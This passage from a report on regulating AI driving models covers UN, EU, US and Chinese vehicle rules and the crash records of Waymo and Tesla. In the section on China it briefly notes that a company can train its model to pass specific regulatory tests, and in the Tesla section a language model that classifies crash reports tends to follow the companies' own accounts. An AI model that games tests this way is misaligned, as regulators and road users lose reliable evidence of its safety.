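The manufacturer has to describe how the system responds to failures. The final changes to GTR 26, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), name a fallback mode, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of automated functions as possible responses. A conventional controller used as a backup to a VLA would fit this list, but the manufacturer would still have to argue that the two don't fail together.

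Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. This is important for learned driving systems because results from one simulator may not hold in another, as the experiments with Alpamayo 1.5 showed. The same requirement applies to generative world models, but their limits are harder to document because nobody can list all the objects they might draw wrongly.

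### Reporting and recording after approval

Manufacturers must monitor how their systems perform on the road and report the results. The regulation's drafters expect these reports to cover warning signs as well as crashes. In October the European Commission presented research on two such signs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision at current speeds. The researchers tested both on SHRP2, a collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a randomly chosen crash is compared with a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the distance measure rates the crash as riskier 88.3 per cent of the time, and the time measure 83.2 per cent.

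Those recordings show people driving, and a VLA can fail differently. For example, it might keep a safe distance from every moving vehicle but ignore a stationary one. A manufacturer would therefore need additional indicators for its own model's faults. One candidate is how often a monitor rejects the planned path.

Each car must also carry a data storage system for automated driving. The final text of GTR 26 requires camera images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a recorded event. A planner that runs ten times a second produces 140 paths in that time. An investigator can see what the cameras recorded, but can't tell from the images alone why the model chose a path. To explain the choice, the manufacturer also has to keep data on the car's recent motion and the other data needed to replay the decision.

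GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the forum may adopt the guidance on all these duties in March 2027. If R185 takes effect in January as expected, authorities could receive the first applications before the guidance is final. AFP quotes the GRVA secretary as saying that a few manufacturers are "already in the starting blocks". In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

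### Do the UN rules mention AI?

The main duties in the draft GTR are technology-neutral. They apply in the same way to a VLA and to a driving system of hand-written rules, and they contain no error rate, data requirement or test for generative models. The drafters discussed AI, and in December 2025 the industry associations CLEPA (suppliers) and OICA (manufacturers) submitted a paper to clarify a "statement on use of artificial intelligence" in connection with the draft (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2025).

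In the next phase, the group will consider whether driving models need their own requirements. In October 2026, Japan proposed a way to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. It named three concerns: people can see little of how the model decides, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may not find the cause of an accident. Japan wants the group first to identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the text. The group's deadline for proposals is January 2029.

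A separate UN informal working group deals with AI in vehicles generally, a subject that has been on GRVA's agenda for years. In 2023 OICA and the UN secretariat presented a draft resolution with definitions, a review of uses and guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group has since collected research, including papers China submitted in March 2026 on measuring the uncertainty of driving software. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the report on GRVA's September 2026 session, GRVA lists AI under continuing work and the texts it adopted concern other subjects, so the group has produced material for rules but no binding rule.

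The most concrete recent proposal came from the Netherlands in October. It would require an AI management system, alongside those for safety, cybersecurity and updates, to cover training data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in service. This would fill a gap, because a general safety audit may not cover in detail how a company selects its training data. The Dutch also present the proposal as a way to avoid AI-specific product tests and the re-approval of model updates.

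That last point departs from a position OICA supported in 2022, GRVA's view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval is itself subject to approval (GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022)). The earlier view is safer for a driving model because an audit of the process can confirm that engineers compared the old and new versions, but not that the comparison caught every new fault. Re-approval at least gives someone outside the company a chance to ask about that comparison.

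For models that a carmaker did not train itself, Britain and its approval authority have considered letting the supplier obtain approval for an automated driving system as a separate unit, as suppliers already can for lights and tyres. An independent auditor would examine the supplier directly, so each carmaker that buys the system would not have to repeat the work. The British paper also lists three risks: the requirements are hard to divide between the companies, the supplier may withhold information from the carmaker, and it may be unclear who is legally responsible.

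### A model that changes by remote update

Three more UN Regulations apply to cars already on sale. A manufacturer might, for example, retrain the VLA in its level 2 cars and send the new version over the mobile network.

Under R155, which covers cybersecurity, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and then an approval for each vehicle type. It has to manage risks from suppliers and its own servers, watch for attacks on cars in use and report regularly to the authority. For the new VLA, it has to protect the training and release process as well as the download. The regulation's annex of known threats dates from 2020 and was not written with prompt injection in mind, but the manufacturer still has to consider it because the risk assessment must also cover relevant risks that the annex doesn't list.

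R156 governs software updates. Its definition of software includes digital data as well as instructions, so new model parameters are an update even if no code changes. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must establish whether it affects a function that an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority and, where necessary, have the approval extended. An identification number stored in the car shows which approved software the car runs.

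The car's owner must be told about the update, and if installation fails or is interrupted, the car must return to its previous version or enter a safe state. This makes it harder to use rejection of old releases as a defence, because the car may need to reinstate the previous version.

R156 works less well for a model in a data centre. If the developer replaces the model, nothing is downloaded to the car, but the car's behaviour may change for every driver at once. The carmaker still has a general duty to tell the authority about changes to an approved type, but it can do so only if it knows about them. Its contract with the developer therefore needs to require advance notice of changes, both for compliance and for the safety case.

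R171 has applied since September 2024 and covers level 2 systems that control both steering and speed. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. The car has to monitor whether the driver is still engaged, warn a driver who isn't, and respond safely if the warnings have no effect. The manufacturer must monitor and report safety-relevant events, and may not describe the system in a way that makes customers overestimate what it can do.

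For the retrained VLA, the authority would examine how the new version behaves within its declared limits and whether the driver can still correct it. R171 sets no maximum rate of wrong paths. Drivers tend to pay less attention when they have not had to intervene for a month, so an update that improves the model may require stricter driver monitoring.

In September, GRVA adopted changes to all three regulations. The changes then go to the World Forum for a vote. They concern how cars identify their software, which authority issues certificates and how continued compliance is checked under R171, and they include no special test for AI.

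### The EU AI Act and its exception for cars

The EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Carmakers do not have to meet these requirements directly for AI that steers type-approved cars, although many technical papers conclude that they do.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product requires third-party assessment. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives a vehicle meets this description. But the two main regulations on approving motor vehicles, 2018/858 and 2019/2144, are in Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and these do not include the articles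 that set out the duties for high-risk systems.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to cars indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amend the two vehicle regulations so that the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for AI safety components. A carmaker has to meet the requirements only as they later appear in vehicle law.

Requirements for generative AI could appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It implements Regulation 2019/2144, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

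The Digital Omnibus of 2026 amends the AI Act and is best known for postponing high-risk duties. The delay doesn't extend those duties to products that were exempt. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 left the vehicle regulations in Section B. It added a provision on testing AI in real conditions to the short list of applicable articles, and this would give carmakers another route to road trials. Parliament and Council can change a proposal, so the consolidated text of Article 2(2) is the reliable source for the exact list.

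The exception covers only systems that are high-risk because they are safety components. A cabin assistant that picks music is not a safety component, so the Act's general rules still apply to it. Its provider must design it so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. An assistant that infers the driver's emotions from their voice could be high-risk under Annex III, a separate list that the exception for cars doesn't cover. Detecting fatigue doesn't count as recognising emotions. The developer of a general-purpose model has its own duties under the Act, such as providing documentation to companies that build the model into their products. These duties may help a carmaker obtain some of the missing records, though they were not written to support a vehicle safety case.

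### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, without type approval from the government. NHTSA can test cars after they go on sale and act against defects. No federal standard sets a required level of performance for an automated driving system or a language model. A carmaker can therefore send a new driving model to its customers without asking NHTSA first, but it remains responsible if the model makes the car unsafe. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

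Existing standards can still obstruct unusual designs because many assume a human driver and conventional controls. NHTSA has examined 81 of these standards in a research project on how they could apply to automated vehicles. This work removes obstacles to building such vehicles but provides little information about whether their software drives well.

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated driving systems. It plans to publish drafts on individual topics and later combine them. The 15 possible chapters include safety management, the safety case, testing methods, behaviour at roadworks, data recording and monitoring after release, so they overlap heavily with GTR 26. None is specifically about AI. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it.

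The United States voted for GTR 26 and is expected to begin the process of adopting it, but the regulation fits poorly with federal law, which requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms so that a manufacturer can tell whether its car complies before certifying it. "Brakes from 100 km/h within 70 metres" meets that test, but "drives like a competent and careful person" depends on an assessor's judgement, and self-certification involves no assessor. NHTSA could make parts of the text binding, such as data recording, and put the rest into guidance. In its January notice, it asked for comments on conflicts between the draft and existing federal standards.

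### Mandatory standards in China

China requires approval before sale and relies on mandatory national standards, labelled GB. Three have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. GB 44495 covers cybersecurity, GB 44496 covers software updates, and GB 44497 covers data recording for automated driving. The first two are similar in scope to R155 and R156. Chinese authorities also require manufacturers to register remote updates.

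The industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems in September 2025 and plans for it to take effect on 1 January 2027. The draft requires the car to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and includes performance tests for the system. These requirements make it more prescriptive than R171 in some respects. The standard would apply to systems like XPENG's VLA 2.0.

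China's representative told the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) in January 2026 that the country's rule for automated driving builds on the draft UN global technical regulation (GTR) and adds more detailed provisions. Specific tests are easier to enforce than the GTR's broad duties, but a company can also train its model to pass them, much as it can train a planner to score well on a benchmark. Both rules were still drafts, and the final limits may differ.

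### When a cabin assistant may change lanes

Suppose a level 2 car has an assistant that can only choose music. The manufacturer then plans an update that lets the driver say "Move into the right lane". The language model interprets the sentence, and the existing assistance system carries out the lane change. The table shows which rules would apply to the update.

| Rules | Assistant chooses music | Assistant can start a lane change |
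|---|---|---|
| R155 | Cover it as a possible way into the car's electronics | Call for a new risk assessment, in which a false command can cause a collision |
| R156 | Require a check that updates leave approved functions alone | Require the manufacturer to consult the authority before release |
| R171 | Don't cover the assistant | Cover the command, the lane change and the driver's supervision |
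| R185 and GTR 26 | Don't apply | Still don't apply, because the driver supervises |
| EU AI Act | General rules, such as disclosing that it is an AI | Probably high-risk, with requirements only through vehicle law |
| United States | No prior approval | No prior approval, but responsibility for any defect |
| China | Cybersecurity and update standards | Also the driver-assistance standard once it takes effect |

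The manufacturer's first legal step under R156 is to assess how the update affects approved functions. A new way to trigger a lane change clearly affects them, even though the steering software stays the same. The team responsible for the cabin may miss this step because it regards the update as a new feature for the assistant. If the company files the update under entertainment, it breaks the rules before any car uses the feature.

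The authority then has to decide what counts as the driver's command. R171 distinguishes between manoeuvres the driver initiates, those the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those the system initiates. A spoken request seems to be driver-initiated. But if the model generates a direction without receiving a request, as one did in the York experiment, the system has in effect initiated the manoeuvre. The manufacturer would need to show that the car can tell the driver's voice from a passenger's and rejects empty or unclear requests.

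Approval is much simpler if the driver confirms a lane change with the indicator stalk. The assistant then only proposes the lane change, and the driver commands it through a part that authorities have assessed for decades. R79, an older steering regulation, already ties assisted lane changes to the indicator.

Once the assistant has access to the steering, it meets the AI Act's definition of a safety component because its failure would endanger people. It therefore probably becomes high-risk and, as part of a type-approved car, falls under the exception in Article 2(2). Read literally, that exception also removes the direct duty to disclose that the assistant is an AI, so it has fewer direct duties under the Act than it had before it gained access to the steering. Vehicle law has to supply the missing requirements.

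If the manufacturer later offers the same assistant in a level 3 car, R185 applies while the car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat may ask for a lane change while watching a film, without checking the neighbouring lane, so the automated driving system has to refuse the request if the manoeuvre would be unsafe. The safety case has to cover both the request and the refusal. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety council have also proposed that the car suspend the activities it allowed during automated driving as soon as it starts to hand back control. The film would then have to stop, but music and navigation could continue.

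## What has driving on public roads shown?

Cars in service encounter situations that no test engineer thought of, and their crashes show how the whole vehicle performs. The most detailed record of driverless cars comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 system, is the subject of several federal investigations.

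The Waymo and Tesla results below are for complete vehicles, so they don't show whether a generative component accounts for a low crash rate or caused a crash. In December 2025, Waymo described a driving model that includes a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, but its crash figures combine all the software releases since its driverless service began. Tesla's FSD also relies on neural networks, and federal crash reports describe what a car did without identifying which part of the software was responsible.

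### Waymo compared with human drivers

The latest independent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. It examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA since 2021, and at first this included even the lightest contact. Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes, so the raw counts are not comparable.

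To get comparable counts, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened during manual driving or on private property, and events that were not crashes, such as running over small debris. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same areas, excluding motorways.

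| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 15% (6–40%) |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 39% (26–59%) |
| Runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
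| Another vehicle runs into it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The intervals in the last two rows include 100 per cent, so the data do not establish a difference for those crashes. The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes.

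Waymo's own analysis of all 271.3 million miles estimates that its vehicles had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The 95 per cent figure is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. If the 58 is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. The reduction is greatest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. It is smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

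The two analyses find similar reductions in injury crashes but use very different crash rates. Waymo counts every alleged injury, which gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues count 0.28. Waymo's human rate is also higher, at 3.77 instead of 1.49, because it adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The choice of human benchmark can change the result considerably. In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is 6.71, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated for the wider urban area. Comparing Waymo's injury rate there with the lower figure would cut the reduction from 90 to 47 per cent, although this would be unfair to Waymo because many human crashes go unreported.

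Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. The preprint covers all companies that report automated driving crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Automated cars could also produce this pattern by braking abruptly and causing others to hit them. Jang finds no sign of this, because automated cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind. But that doesn't show how hard they had braked beforehand.

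### Objections to the comparison

Both comparisons use the average driver, who is easier to beat than a careful one. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that a crash rate below the average driver's does not by itself make a system safe. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, sober driver in its tests before release, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its road record therefore supports the claim that its cars are better than the average driver, but does not show that they match the competent and careful driver required by UN Regulation No. 185.

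In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were also empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often crashes cause injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with a deployed airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole improvement, though they probably make the injury figures look somewhat better.

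According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

Companies write the descriptions of their own crashes, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of them. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify similar descriptions and compared its answers with other fields in the reports. In 20 of 112 crashes with a deployed airbag, the description left out the airbag and the model rated the crash too minor to report. The model's answers also tended to follow the company's account. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only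 7. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions themselves and counted airbag crashes from a separate field in the reports, so they avoided some of these errors. Even if omissions had hidden a third of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would be 1.92 per million miles, still less than half the human rate.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied self-driving safety, told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that the company would need a billion miles before anyone knew its fatality rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three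 chance of having none.

Remote human help also makes crash rates harder to interpret. When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can request information from a remote worker. If the worker's answer prevents a collision, both the car and the worker contributed to the low crash rate. Two fleets with the same rate could need very different amounts of help, so to compare them, researchers would need to know how often each car requests help and what happens when nobody answers.

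The federal reports use one category for people who steer a car remotely and people who only advise it, so they don't show which kind of help a car had. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, put its driverless cars in that category, while Waymo entered "none" even though it uses remote assistance. The "none" entries from 2021 to 2024 cover 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

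### Emergency scenes, floods and roadworks

A car can cause serious harm without crashing. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA said these were not rare exceptions and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448.

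The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo as the obvious target. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that in June a police officer had to move a Waymo that was blocking the road for crews on their way to a gas explosion at an apartment building. A delay like this would not appear in a crash rate. Stopping when a car cannot interpret a scene is a common safeguard and often the safest response, but a car stopped in front of a fire engine is itself a danger.

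In a letter, NHTSA told developers to prioritize the problem and present their solutions at meetings by the end of July. The letter was not binding and set no performance standard (Mondaq, 2026). Representative Kevin Mullin of California later introduced a bill that would require operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of a closed area within two minutes of a notice. It would also require NHTSA to set minimum performance standards within two years. The hotline and closures would reduce the harm even if the driving software still misread the scene.

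Waymo also recalled its driving software twice in the weeks before the letter. The first recall, dated 1 May, covered 3,791 systems. NHTSA (2026) says the software may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. This wording suggests that the car reacted to something ahead but chose the wrong action, in which case better detection alone would not fix the fault. The second, dated 12 June, covered 3,871 systems that NHTSA says might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway.

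In both cases one fault affected thousands of cars. The second recall also shows the limits of the favourable crash figures. Both comparisons with human drivers exclude freeways, which the company has only recently added, so a low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how safe the cars are there.

### What Tesla's record measures

With a level 2 system, the crash rate depends on both the driver and the software. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and an alert driver misses 1 in 1,000 of them. That leads to one crash per million miles. An improved version makes one such error every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown used to it and now misses 1 in 100. The crash rate is the same, although the software makes a tenth as many dangerous errors. The crash rate alone therefore doesn't show how often either version would cause a dangerous situation without a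 driver.

The record can also make the software look worse than it is. Companies must report a crash if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver had already taken over, so the automation was not necessarily at fault in a reported crash.

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility shows how evidence from public roads can reveal a fault and test a remedy. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in these conditions, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, and Electrek reported that investigators were examining six more possible cases. NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

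Investigators suspect that FSD does not properly detect when its cameras' view has become poor, and so does not warn the driver in time, according to Transport Topics. They have not made a final finding. Tesla developed an update to address the problem, but a check against the nine crashes found that it might have prevented only three, CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports. The update therefore seems inadequate. Even if it would have prevented all nine, that would not have proved it adequate, because the next crash may involve a different kind of glare or fog. Engineers would also have to measure how often the new warning appears unnecessarily, since drivers learn to ignore false alarms.

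The suspected fault resembles one seen in tests of vision-language models, several of which stayed just as confident when glare made their answers worse. The resemblance doesn't show that FSD uses such a model, but any camera-based system needs a way to recognise when its view has deteriorated.

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It covers 2.9 million vehicles, and NHTSA was examining 62 complaints by December, as Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to always be ready to intervene. Regulators say many drivers in accidents reported that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. If so, telling drivers to stay ready is a weak safeguard, because they may have only a moment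 to notice the error and correct it.

Another inquiry concerns how Tesla reports crashes. Late or missing reports would distort every count based on them. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used federal records to describe three additional deadly crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, was engaged. Redactions in those records make it hard for outsiders to establish what happened, and a death rate can't be calculated without the miles driven.

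Tesla publishes safety statistics and has repeatedly claimed that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called these statistics misleading and incomplete. A fair comparison must account for where drivers use the system. If they use it mainly on easy roads and take over on difficult ones, its crash rate will be low even if the software adds nothing to safety.

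Tesla's driverless cars have a much shorter record. On 3 September 2026, the company began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit is not a finding about how well the car drives.

In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The evidence listed in the agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) includes three video links and no crashes, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. Videos can show that speeding occurred, but not how often. Outsiders would need Tesla's driverless mileage to calculate a rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo shares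 such data while other companies do not.

### Cabin assistants and models known to be generative

Federal crash reports are a poor source of evidence about cabin assistants because reporting is required only for crashes with driving automation engaged. If a driver is steering the car and crashes while reading an assistant's answer, the crash does not have to be reported under that rule. Even a police report may list only "distraction" without mentioning the assistant. To find out whether assistants contribute to crashes, investigators would have to check the time of each crash against the assistant's log, and compare drivers who were talking to the assistant with similar drivers who were not.

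XPENG's VLA 2.0 is the clearest case of a generative type of model used for driving in cars that customers own. The company reports how many users switch on its driving features, which measures popularity rather than safety. Assessing safety would require the number of crashes, the miles driven with the system on, and how often drivers intervened. Because the system is level 2, even a complete crash record would have the same limitation as Tesla's. Intervention data would be more informative if the company separated interventions that prevented a crash from those in which the driver just wanted to go faster.

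### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring cars in service can reveal situations that engineers did not anticipate, such as a flooded road or a fire station exit. It also shows how people respond to the system over months, including whether supervising drivers stop paying attention. Tests before release can include only the situations their designers chose, and test drivers know they are being watched.

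Operators need reports from firefighters, police and other road users as well as the cars' own logs, because a car that does not recognise a flare as a warning will not record that it failed to respond to one. They also need a way to match these reports with the stored sensor data.

Frequent events are the easiest to monitor. If a fleet brakes hard once every 10,000 miles, it will do so about 1,000 times in 10 million miles, which is enough to detect a rise of about 10 per cent after an update. Engineers can then examine the recordings for a new fault before it causes a serious crash. But this only works if hard braking is related to the fault. If the planner fails to detect an obstacle, the vehicle will not brake for it, so the fault will not add to the count.

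Changes in reporting can be mistaken for changes in safety. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, so a drop in the number of minor crashes after that date may reflect only the new rule. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Towing is also a misleading sign of a crash's severity, because operators often tow an automated car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

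Severe faults can remain hidden for months even in a large fleet. If the cars drive 4 million miles a week and a fault causes a severe crash once in 100 million miles, that crash will occur every 25 weeks on average. After a fix, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles, or 75 weeks, without such a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. Engineers therefore have to check the fix by recreating the failure on a track or in simulation. They use the road data mainly to find out whether the fault returns in a form they didn't recreate.
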